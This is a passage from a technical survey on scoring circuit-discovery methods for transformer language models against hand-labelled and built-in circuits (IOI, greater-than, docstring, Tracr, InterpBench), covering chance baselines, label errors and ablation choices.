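F1 is harder to exploit because it penalises both kinds of error, but its maximum over all cutoffs is still biased upwards. Selecting every head in GPT-2 small gives an F1 of 52/170, or 0.31, against the 26 labels, so every ranking has a best F1 of at least 0.31, even one that puts all the labelled heads last. A random ranking cut at 20 has an expected F1 of 0.16. It is therefore unfair to compare one method's best F1 with another method's F1 at a preset cutoff, or with the chance level at a single cutoff.

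O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used the labels in this way to select the circuits for some of their tests. They scored each head by how many learned codes appeared only on prompts where the task applied, then kept the heads above the threshold with the highest F1. The IOI circuit they selected had 40 heads, compared with 26 in the reference set. For "greater-than", where the model must complete a date range with a later year, they selected 29 heads, compared with nine labelled ones. At most nine of those 29 could be correct, so precision could not exceed 0.31 even at the threshold with the highest F1.

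O'Neill and Bui also found that the best threshold was about the same for both tasks. This suggests choosing the threshold on one task and reporting the score on another, which would be fairer. An evaluator can also set *k* to the number of heads they can study, or use *k* = *m*. The last option uses the labels, but only their number, and it gives every method the same cutoff.

The choice of *k* can also change how large one method's lead appears. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares estimated rankings with activation patching on the greater-than task, counting how many heads the two top-*k* lists share. In GPT-2, ordinary attribution patching recovered 70.1% of the heads at *k* = 5, 51.7% at 10 and 49.1% at 20. A version with a second-order correction recovered 83.2%, 59.4% and 53.8%, so its lead shrank from about 13 percentage points at *k* = 5 to about five at *k* = 20. In Pythia-410M,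 two corrected versions switched order between *k* = 10 and *k* = 20, though by less than a point. Reporting several cutoffs, all fixed in advance, shows when a comparison depends on *k*.

### Signed and absolute scores

The invented method ranked heads by absolute score, so a head that strongly lowers the logit difference could rank as high as one that strongly raises it. Suppose the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, are at ranks 5 and 10, and are the only heads with negative scores. If the evaluator sorts by signed score instead, both drop to the bottom of the list and the unlabelled heads at ranks 21 and 22 enter the top 20:

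| Ranking | Labelled heads in the top 20 | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 15 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Signed score | 13 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The method measured the same effects in both cases. Its score is lower in the second because the reference set includes heads that work against the right answer, while the signed ranking puts heads that support it first. If the evaluator removed the two negative heads from the reference set, they would count as errors in an absolute ranking.

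Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that both goals are valid but need separate metrics. Their two metrics measure how well circuits of many sizes perform when everything outside them is ablated. One favours methods that find components with a positive effect, and the other favours methods that find any component with a strong effect, including a harmful one. They note that many earlier studies searched for one kind of component and evaluated with a metric suited to the other.

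Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the benchmark's second metric gives a method no credit for getting the sign of an effect right. A method that correctly identifies harmful components will include them in its circuit because their absolute scores are large, which can lower the circuit's performance and worsen the method's result. An evaluator using overlap metrics can keep the sign information by ranking heads by absolute score and separately checking whether each negative name mover has a negative score.

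A rank alone can also be ambiguous. Head 9.6 ranks low under some of the methods in *Matryoshka attribution*. If the ranking is signed, the head's score could be strongly negative, or it could be near zero if few heads score below zero. Ranking by absolute score would separate these two cases, which have different implications for what the head does.

### How much overlap chance produces

If someone drew *k* heads at random from a model with *N* heads, the expected number of labelled heads among them would be

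$$E[c] = \frac{km}{N} = \frac{20 \times 26}{144} = 3.6$$

Chance precision is therefore *m/N*, or 0.18, at every cutoff, while chance recall is *k/N* and rises with the cutoff. The count follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its standard deviation is

$$SD = \sqrt{k\,\frac{m}{N}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{N-k}{N-1}} = 1.6$$

About 4% of random draws would contain seven or more labelled heads. The invented method found 15, about seven standard deviations above the mean. For the 18-head list, a random draw would contain 2.5 listed heads on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the method found 12.

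The same calculation gives a chance baseline for the overlaps in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Two random lists of *k* heads from a model with *N* heads share a fraction *k/N* on average. With 144 heads, that is 3.5% at *k* = 5 and 13.9% at *k* = 20. The overlap of 70.1% at *k* = 5 is therefore about 20 times chance, while the overlap of 49.1% at *k* = 20 is only about 3.5 times chance.

Average precision and AUC, which summarize the whole ranking, also have chance levels. When 26 of 144 heads are labeled, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.21 and an expected AUC of 0.50. The standard deviation of that AUC is 0.06, so an AUC of 0.60 would be weak evidence that a method had found anything. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, random scores for the edges had a mean AUC of 0.44 over three seeds. Comparing a method with a few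 random rankings can therefore mislead an evaluator who ignores how much those rankings vary.

#### Matching the layers

A uniform draw is often too weak a baseline, because both the labelled heads and the selected heads tend to be concentrated in certain layers. Half of the 26 IOI heads are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, which contain a quarter of the model's heads. Drawing 20 heads at random from those three layers would find 7.2 labelled heads on average, twice as many as a uniform draw from the whole model. Direct logit attribution tends to favour late layers, so it could beat the uniform baseline even if it ranked the heads within each layer poorly.

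A layer-matched draw takes the same number of heads from each layer as the method selected. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, the expected overlap is

$$E[c_{\text{matched}}] = \sum_\ell \frac{k_\ell\, m_\ell}{12}$$

where the two counts are the selected and labelled heads in layer ℓ. Suppose the invented top 20 are spread over the layers like this:

| Layer | Selected heads | Labelled heads in the layer | Expected overlap |
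|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 6.0 |

The other five labelled heads are in layers 0 to 4, where the method selected nothing. Matching the layers raises the number of labelled heads expected by chance from 3.6 to 6.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The 15 that the method found are still more than five standard deviations above chance, but finding seven would no longer be unusual, as it would have been when chance was 3.6.

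The difference can be larger in bigger models. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) compared the top 100 heads that audio language models use to follow a speaker with the top 100 for a written version of the task. The models have 1,024 or 1,600 heads, so two sets of 100 drawn uniformly at random would share about six to ten. When Das drew one set at random from the layers that the real set occupied, the average overlap rose to 24.5, 19.9 and 19.5 heads in the three models, because the selected heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The real sets shared 66, 71 and 74 heads, far more than either baseline. An overlap of 22 heads would be at least twice the uniform baseline but close to the layer-matched one.

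For one of the models, Das also estimated the highest agreement to expect by repeating the ranking on separate recordings. The two lists shared 94 of 100 heads. Two methods are unlikely to agree more closely than one method agrees with itself on new data, so this overlap is a more realistic maximum than 100%.

Layer matching removes credit that a method may deserve, because finding the layers that matter for a task is a real result if nobody knew them already. The uniform baseline tests whether a ranking is better than choosing heads with no knowledge. The layer-matched baseline tests whether the ranking also picks out the right heads within those layers, so it is the one needed to validate individual heads.

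### How label errors change precision

All these scores treat the labels as correct. To allow for mistakes, let *e* be the share of the selected labelled heads that are not really involved in the behaviour, and *u* the share of the selected unlabelled heads that are. Of the *k* selected heads, *kP* have labels, and *kP*(1 − *e*) of those are involved. Another *k*(1 − *P*) have no label, and *k*(1 − *P*)*u* of those are involved. Adding the two and dividing by *k* gives

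$$P_{\text{true}} = P(1-e) + (1-P)u$$

In the invented ranking, suppose three of the 15 labelled heads are not involved and two of the five unlabelled heads are. Then *e* = 0.2, *u* = 0.4, and the true precision is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, slightly below the measured 0.75. The measured value would have been too low if there had been more missing labels than false ones.

Three doubtful labels is plausible for this circuit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revises some of the roles using its own scores and leaves out heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, the three that Wang and colleagues had called fuzzy. It also gives roles to heads that had none, such as 0.5. These revisions concern roles rather than involvement in IOI, so they suggest which labels to check but do not provide values for *e* or *u*.

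If *e* and *u* are the same for two methods, label errors do not change which one is better as long as *e* + *u* is below 1. The formula can be rewritten as

$$P_{\text{true}} = u + P(1-e-u)$$

which rises with *P*. The errors shrink the gap between the methods, however. With *e* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.4, a measured lead of 0.15 corresponds to a true lead of only 0.06.

The order can reverse when the errors affect the methods differently. Suppose method A patches heads with the original researchers' corrupted prompts and repeats most of their mistakes, while method B relies on a different kind of evidence and finds some of the heads they missed:

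| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled heads in the top 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Labelled but not involved | 3 (*e* = 0.20) | 1 (*e* = 0.08) |
| Unlabelled but involved | 1 (*u* = 0.20) | 4 (*u* = 0.50) |
| Measured precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| True precision | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A leads by three heads according to the labels, but B actually found two more of the involved heads than A did. Reversing a three-head lead takes at least four wrong or missing labels, all favouring the same method, which would be unlikely if the errors were random.

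An evaluator can estimate *u* by running further tests on the selected heads that have no label. The invented ranking has only five such heads, and each one changes *u* by 0.2, so the estimate will be rough. True recall is much harder to estimate because its denominator is the number of involved heads in the whole model. If 14 of the top 20 were involved and the model had 29 involved heads, the true recall would be 0.48. Finding all 29 would require testing heads that neither the method nor the original researchers had selected.

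### When some heads matter more than others

Precision and recall count every labelled head equally. Missing the most important name mover lowers recall against the 26 labels by 1/26 (about 0.04), the same as missing a backup head that barely affects an ordinary run.

One way to see what a score leaves out is to break recall down by role. Suppose the invented top 20 include these heads:

| Role | Found | Labelled |
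|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 |
| Induction | 3 | 4 |
| Duplicate token | 0 | 3 |
| Previous token | 0 | 2 |
| Backup name mover | 3 | 8 |

The ranking found all the heads that choose and write the name but none of the duplicate token or previous token heads earlier in the circuit, a difference that the overall recall of 0.58 does not show. Zhang and colleagues give a similar breakdown by average rank. Their paraphrase method put the three name movers at a mean rank of 2.3, where the best possible value is 2, while attribution patching with integrated gradients put them at 6.3. The paraphrase method was therefore better at finding the name movers, despite its lower average precision.

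Another remedy is to weight each labelled head by its measured effect. With the activation patching score Δ as the weight, weighted recall is the share of the reference set's total effect that the selected heads account for:

$$R_w@k = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{top } k \,\cap\, \text{labelled}} |\Delta_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{labelled}} |\Delta_h|}$$

Suppose the absolute effects of the 26 heads add up to 10 logits and the 15 selected heads account for 9 of them. Weighted recall is 0.90, much higher than the unweighted 0.58, because the 11 missed heads have small effects. Swapping the most important selected head, with an effect of 2.0 logits, for a missed head with an effect of 0.1 leaves unweighted recall at 0.58 but lowers weighted recall to 0.71.

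Weighting also reduces the importance of the disputed backup heads. If they have little effect in an ordinary run, they get small weights, so including them in the reference set hardly changes the score.

A cruder version counts only the components whose measured effect exceeds a minimum. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* scores a ranking of pairs, each consisting of a head and a change to its attention, against the measured effects of those changes on IOI. The average precision was only 0.65, but the top 3% of the ranking contained every pair that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60. The ranking was therefore better for finding the strongest effects than its average precision suggests.

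Both versions rely on effects measured one head at a time, which sometimes do not reflect a head's importance in IOI. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching gives the S-inhibition heads low individual scores, although they work together and are critical for the task. The method lost some of these heads when it kept only a small share of the edges. Weights based on such scores would give only a small penalty for missing the S-inhibition heads. The low scores may depend on the variant used, since Zhang and colleagues found these heads at a mean rank of 6.8 with integrated gradients. Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers, but it would get almost no weight if its low rank under causal interventions reflects an effect near zero.

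Weights from activation patching, like the IOI labels, favour methods that patch with the same prompts. Measuring the weights on separate prompts removes the advantage of fitting the same noise, but the method and the weights would still both miss any effects that the corrupted prompts don't reveal. If a few heads carry most of the weight, the score mainly measures whether a method found them. Effect-weighted recall is therefore more useful alongside the unweighted score and the breakdown by role than as a replacement for them.

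## How methods have scored on labelled and built-in circuits

Most tests of circuit recovery use the same three hand-labelled circuits: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and the docstring task in a four-layer model. Researchers have also scored methods on models into which they built a known circuit, which makes the labels exact. Scores depend on the method, the metric and the type of ablation, so the method that scores highest in one comparison may not in another.

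### Recovery as classification of edges

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as binary classification, in which a good method keeps the edges that belong to the published circuit and rejects the rest. They compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted to this task. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the model's components, trading off how closely the output matches the full model's against how many components are kept. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) gives each component a gradient-based score and keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones. In the adapted version, this score is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate, normalised within each layer.

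These are the AUCs when the methods tried to match the full model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and replaced removed components with their values on corrupted prompts:

| Circuit | ACDC, edges | Subnetwork probing, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | Subnetwork probing, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
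| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |

ACDC had the highest AUC in every row. Comparing the node columns is fairer, because subnetwork probing and HISP select nodes and automatically keep every edge between them.

ACDC no longer led on two of the three circuits when the methods optimised each task's own metric instead. Its edge AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI, where the metric is the logit difference, and from 0.853 to 0.461 on greater-than. HISP then scored highest on IOI (0.836), and subnetwork probing scored highest on greater-than (0.812).

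Opposing heads explain part of the drop on IOI. Deleting an edge that carries a negative name mover's output raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes it at any threshold. Some of the circuits ACDC found on IOI had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on these prompts. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, in either direction, but ACDC still needed a very low threshold to recover the negative name movers, which left 443 edges in the circuit.

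An AUC of 0.461 is below 0.5 but may not be worse than chance. ACDC returns a set of circuits instead of a ranking, and Conmy and colleagues joined the resulting points pessimistically. If a method returned a single circuit with half of the labelled edges and half of the unlabelled ones, as random selection would, the pessimistic curve through that point would have an area of 0.25, not 0.5. The chance baseline therefore depends on how many circuits a method returns and how widely they are spread, and the published AUC tables do not include random circuits.

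A method can also look much better at a single threshold than across all of them. For the greater-than task, Conmy and colleagues highlight an ACDC circuit of 68 edges, all of which belong to the published circuit. Their version of that circuit has 262 edges, so precision was 1.00 and recall about 0.26. The run optimised the task's own metric, and with that metric ACDC's AUC over the full range of thresholds was 0.461.

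The tables give one AUC for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and the IOI experiments used 50 sentences from a single template. Conmy and colleagues came to prefer KL divergence by comparing metrics on these same circuits, so the KL results do not establish how well that choice would work on a new circuit.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* included one control to check whether ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing find circuits that do not exist. On a separate induction task, it applied the methods to a trained network and to the same network with its weights scrambled. All three methods came closer to the full model's output in the trained network, so they were responding to something it had learned. However, HISP and subnetwork probing also fit the scrambled network to some extent, particularly with zero ablation, which suggests that they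 are more prone than ACDC to this error.

### Faster methods on the same circuits

ACDC took several hours on IOI when it kept more than a tenth of the edges. Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed edge attribution patching as a faster alternative in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The method applies attribution patching to edges, multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. Averaged over the tasks they tested, it had a higher AUC than ACDC and the other existing methods.

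O'Neill and Bui explain that edge attribution patching cannot use the KL divergence from the full model because that divergence is at its minimum of zero before anything is ablated, which makes every gradient zero. The method has to use a task metric such as the logit difference, although ACDC did poorly on IOI with that metric. Edge attribution patching can still recover opposing components because it ranks edges by absolute score.

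Edge attribution patching recovers labelled circuits well, even though its scores for individual edges agree only weakly with those from activation patching. It can do so if most labelled edges still rank above most unlabelled ones.

#### Scoring heads by discrete codes

O'Neill and Bui's method scores heads without ablation. For each task, they prepared 250 prompts that the model can complete and 250 corrupted ones with no correct answer. They averaged each head's output over the token positions, trained a sparse autoencoder with 200 dictionary entries on ten examples, and replaced each output with the index of its most active entry. This index is the head's discrete code for that prompt, and the head's score depends on how many of its codes occur only on the uncorrupted prompts.

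They then applied a softmax to the scores of all the heads and selected the heads above a threshold. The softmax preserves the order of the heads, so it doesn't affect AUC or precision and recall at *k*, but it does affect which heads pass a fixed threshold. The values sum to one, so they average 1/144 in GPT-2 small and 1/1,024 in a model with 1,024 heads. A threshold that suits both IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small could therefore select far too few heads in a larger model. Applying the softmax within each layer does change the order, because a head can then rank highly just by scoring above weak heads in its layer. This version had a clearly lower AUC on IOI and docstring.

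The table compares the code method's node AUCs with ACDC's under both metrics:

| Circuit | Codes, tuned for each task | Codes, fixed settings | ACDC, task metric | ACDC, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.945 | 0.915 ± 0.014 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| Greater-than | 0.821 | 0.832 ± 0.058 | 0.766 | 0.890 |
| IOI | 0.854 | 0.853 ± 0.016 | 0.777 | 0.880 |

O'Neill and Bui's detailed comparison uses the task-metric column, on the grounds that their method also relies on a single label for each prompt. The tuned version of their method beats ACDC on all three circuits by that metric, but loses on all three when ACDC uses KL divergence, as Conmy and colleagues recommend. The code method is still far faster, taking seconds on GPT-2 small, and doesn't require users to choose an ablation metric. It also found both negative name movers, since a head can have distinctive codes whether it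 helps or harms the answer.

O'Neill and Bui report their largest lead on the greater-than task, where an edge-level version of their method scores 0.963 and ACDC scores 0.461. This version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads, but it then uses the counts to classify heads. ACDC's score is for classifying edges, so the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret.

Unlike Conmy and colleagues, O'Neill and Bui report the spread over repeated training runs, which affects the conclusions. On greater-than, the fixed-settings version scored 0.832 and subnetwork probing scored 0.811, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.058. On IOI, the scores were 0.853 and 0.797, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations.

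They also tried a much simpler score, the size of the difference between a head's average output on ordinary and corrupted prompts. With about 500 examples, it reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the code method's results. It did worse on docstring as the number of examples grew, so the autoencoder seems to add robustness. But much of the information about which heads are in the IOI and greater-than circuits may come from the contrast between the two sets of prompts, which any method could use.

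None of the three circuits was a held-out test of the method. O'Neill and Bui compared five kinds of corrupted prompt on greater-than by their AUC against the labels. They also found that training the autoencoder on more examples lowered the AUC on IOI and greater-than, so they used only ten. Someone studying an unlabelled task could not discover that more data makes the result worse.

### Recovery as supporting evidence

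Some newer studies use labelled circuits as one check among several. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that simultaneously learns which components matter and what broad role they play. Each attention head or individual MLP neuron gets three learned coefficients, one for being unimportant, one for a "passthrough" role (mainly moving information) and one for a "functional" role (transforming it). Training alternates between finding the important components and assigning their roles, using how much each component changes the similarity between token positions.

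On IOI in GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues measured the share of the published circuit that each method recovered with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes. S3martCirc did about as well as activation patching and better than the other baselines, including attribution patching and two methods that learn masks. This is recall without precision, and the neurons make it difficult to interpret. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and the published IOI circuit contains only heads. A random draw of 200 nodes would include 0.14 of the 26 labelled heads on average. A method that simply preferred heads to neurons could do far better:

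| Selection of 200 nodes | Expected recall of the 26 heads |
|---|---|
| Uniform draw from all heads and neurons | 0.5% |
| 50 random heads and 150 neurons | 35% |
| 100 random heads and 100 neurons | 69% |
| All 144 heads and 56 neurons | 100% |

The last row achieves perfect recovery without using any information about IOI, although Zheng and colleagues write that this is unachievable because there are so many nodes to choose from. A better baseline would draw the same number of heads and the same number of neurons as the method selected. Some of activation patching's high recall might also come from favouring heads, since an entire head usually has a larger effect than one neuron.

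Zheng and colleagues tried five weightings between matching the model's output distribution and predicting the right answer. For IOI in GPT-2 they used 0.75, which recovered the most of the labelled IOI circuit and also gave the best accuracy. They may have chosen it for its accuracy, but either way the recovery score is not independent of the choice.

The other labelled test of S3martCirc is a task in which GPT-2 completes a three-letter acronym. The method found four of the eight published heads. Its circuits for the task averaged about 60 nodes, so most of the selected nodes had no label to check them against. The role it assigned matched the published one for heads 1.0 and 11.4. Earlier researchers had found that the other two heads, 8.11 and 10.10, could each play either of two roles depending on the intervention, so their labels are a weak test of role assignment.

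#### Circuits outside the training set

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) tests recovery on behaviours that its method was not trained on. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that prunes edges from GPT-2 small. The reward favours small circuits but heavily penalises those whose output strays too far from the full model's. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring), then froze it and applied it to seven others, six of which had components named in earlier research.

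| New behaviour | Named components recovered | Edges in the policy's circuit | Edges in ACDC's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 7 of 7 | 628 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 11 of 12 | 480 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 7 of 8 | 491 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 5 of 5 | 1,175 | 108 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9 of 9 | 779 | 155 |
| Multiple choice | 3 of 3 | 819 | 217 |

The policy recovered 42 of the 44 components. Recovery is one of three validity checks, and the other two are whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether a random circuit of equal size fails to reproduce it.

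The chance level for the recovery check could be very high, because each edge connects two components and a few hundred edges can touch almost all of the graph's 158 nodes. Each head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 of the 32,491 edges. If a component counts as recovered once the circuit includes any of its edges, a random draw of 480 edges would recover a given head about 99.8% of the time. If recovery instead required at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, chance recovery would be much lower for late heads. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, and a random draw of 480 would include at least one of them only about 3% of the time.

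Khadka's comparison with random circuits does not settle this, because it measures how well those circuits reproduce the model's output, not how many named components they contain. It would also help to count the named components in ACDC's circuits, which are much smaller and each reached the target of 0.9 on the study's measure of agreement with the full model. Recovering 7 of the 8 acronym components with 103 edges would be stronger evidence than recovering them with 491.

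For every behaviour, including the new ones, attribution patching with integrated gradients first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, and the policy can only prune that set. The named components may already be common among those edges. Khadka found that 30% to 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits would be missing from an equally large circuit chosen by attribution scores alone, so the policy does not merely copy the ranking. Comparing its component recovery with that of a random draw from the 3,000 candidates would show how much the policy adds.

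Testing on new behaviours avoids a problem with the ACDC and code-method results, which came from the same circuits used to choose the settings. However, Khadka left out induction because a circuit that reproduces it in GPT-2 small needs a candidate set of about 16,000 edges, too many for the policy to handle. The six labelled behaviours may therefore favour methods that look for compact circuits.

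### Building the circuit into the model

All of these scores depend on hand-made labels, which have gaps and errors. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem. A researcher writes a short program using operations that a transformer can perform, and Tracr compiles it directly into weights, without training. The compiler records where it put each operation, so the correct labels are known exactly.

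Conmy and colleagues tested two models with built-in circuits. One calculates, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence a, x, b, x, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The other reverses a list. Their circuits have 10 and 15 edges respectively. The researchers first made corrupted inputs by shuffling the examples, but this left the position information unchanged, so the methods missed every component that depended only on position. The researchers fixed this by randomising the position information as well. Even with exact labels, patching can only find components whose output differs between the original and corrupted inputs.

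O'Neill and Bui scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on four Tracr programs, including the same two. The score is weak evidence for their method because they built the negative examples from the models' known weights. A compiled model performs only one task, so no input turns its circuit off. To create negative examples, they instead set the internal vectors of the active parts of heads to zero and added random noise to those of the inactive parts. The test therefore mainly confirms that the code method can detect a difference imposed on exactly the right components. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that creating the examples this way made the task relatively simple.

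#### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Compiled weights look quite unlike those of a trained model. InterpBench, a collection that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, offers a compromise in which gradient descent finds the weights but the researchers still specify the circuit. They begin with a simple program that has named intermediate variables, and assign each variable to particular components of a transformer. One training step works roughly as follows:

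1. Run the program on one input, but replace an intermediate variable with its value from a second input, and record the answer.
2. Run the transformer on the first input, but replace the outputs of the components assigned to that variable with their outputs on the second input.
3. Adjust the weights so that the transformer gives the same answer as the program.

These steps make the chosen components behave like the variable, but other components could still influence the answer. InterpBench therefore adds a second kind of swap, in which a component outside the circuit takes its value from another input, and training penalises any resulting change in the answer. The collection includes versions of Tracr programs and a simplified IOI circuit.

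The labels are exact only to the extent that this training succeeds. If a component outside the circuit still has a small effect, finding it is correct about the model but counts as a false positive under the labels. Researchers can measure such effects by repeating the swaps on new inputs.

Mueller and colleagues include an InterpBench model with an IOI circuit in their benchmark, MIB. They know which edges this model should use, so they can calculate an AUC against those edges and compare it with the AUC of random edge scores. For the ordinary language models in MIB, whose correct edges are unknown, they use the ablation-based metrics described earlier. Across the whole benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn a mask were the best at locating circuits. The InterpBench result covers only one small circuit, so it gives little evidence of how performance varies from one behaviour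 to another.

### Whether the two kinds of model agree

Conmy and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison of method rankings on hand-labelled and compiled circuits. These are the edge AUCs when each method optimised the task's own metric:

| Circuit | ACDC, corrupted | HISP, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | ACDC, zero | HISP, zero | Subnetwork probing, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
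| Docstring | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.482 |
| Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| IOI | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.836 | 0.393 |
| Proportion (Tracr) | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| Reverse (Tracr) | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

With zero ablation, ACDC recovers both compiled Tracr circuits perfectly, and subnetwork probing comes second. On IOI with the same ablation, HISP scores far higher than both, and ACDC's AUC is only 0.447. An evaluator who chose a method from the Tracr results would therefore choose one that does poorly on IOI. The rankings also differ with corrupted activations, where subnetwork probing is the best method on greater-than but the worst on both compiled circuits.

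Zero ablation probably works so well on compiled models because their unused components already output zero. Ablating them changes nothing, so ACDC deletes exactly the unused edges. In a trained model, nearly every head has a nonzero output, and setting it to zero can disturb the computation even if the head has nothing to do with the task.

HISP's values in the table are identical under both ablations, although its formula should give different scores for each. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC had the highest AUC on the list-reversal task, but with corrupted activations their table gives HISP 0.577 and ACDC 0.200. Each compiled circuit has only 10 or 15 edges, so a few misranked edges can change an AUC substantially. For these reasons, the exact figures for the compiled models deserve less weight than the contrast between ablations, which is large on both tasks.

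InterpBench models should be closer to language models in this respect, because their weights come from training and their unused components may still be active. But that training also penalises any influence from outside the circuit, which discourages the kind of undocumented contribution that Wang and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 small. Unless the designers include backup or opposing heads in the program, a method's score does not depend on whether it finds them.

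Exact labels are most useful for identifying false positives, since an unlabelled head in GPT-2 small may be a real component that the original researchers missed. Poor recovery in a model with a built-in circuit can also reveal a fault in the method or in the corrupted inputs, as when Conmy and colleagues shuffled the examples but not the positions. A method that recovers a built-in circuit poorly may still work well on language models. With corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.200 on list reversal but 0.869 on IOI with the same ablation and KL divergence.

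## Measuring the effect of ablating the selected heads

Unlike precision and recall, an ablation experiment needs no labels. But there are many ways to disable a head, and they can give very different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

An experimenter has to decide what to replace a head's output with, whether to do this for the selected heads or for all the others, whether to replace the output everywhere or only for some connections and positions, and how to measure the result.

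### Choosing the replacement

Zero ablation works on any task, but replacing a head's output with zeros can disrupt a trained model even if the head does nothing for the task, because later layers were trained on the head's usual output.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt. Both remove information that varies between prompts but keep whatever is the same in all of them. Suppose a head signals that a name should come next, and writes the same vector on every IOI prompt. Zero ablation would remove this signal and lower the probability of "Mary", while mean ablation over IOI prompts would change nothing. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for finding only the part that chooses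 between the names. The choice of prompts for the mean also matters, because using an average over general text would remove most of the signal that a name comes next.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. If a name mover's replacement output comes from a prompt about Alice, the model loses evidence for "Mary" and also receives evidence for "Alice". Only the harm from deletion reflects what the head contributed.

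Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the one constant vector that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M(x;\, o_h = a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the full model's prediction on prompt *x*, and *L* measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from it. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected loss from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the losses from constant ones, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from zero, mean or randomly resampled values is spoofing.

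They measured the effect of ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI. The table shows how large the optimal-ablation effect was compared with the effect of each other method, and how closely each method's ranking agreed with patching from a matched corrupted prompt:

| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with matched patching |
|---|---|---|
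| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, at least 89% of the zero-ablation effect was therefore spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 suggests that zero ablation also changes which components look important.

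The constant used in optimal ablation is fitted to IOI prompts, so it can still give later layers the information that a name comes next, as a mean over those prompts can. The best constant also depends on which other components are ablated, so Li and Janson could not use optimal ablation inside ACDC or edge attribution patching, which would need a new fit for every candidate circuit. Fitting constants for one list of 20 heads is feasible, but an evaluator who compares that list with random heads should fit constants for the random heads too, because otherwise the selected heads get a less disruptive form of ablation than the controls.

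### Choosing what to replace

Miller and colleagues describe four versions of the experiment, depending on the prompt and on which components receive the replacement:

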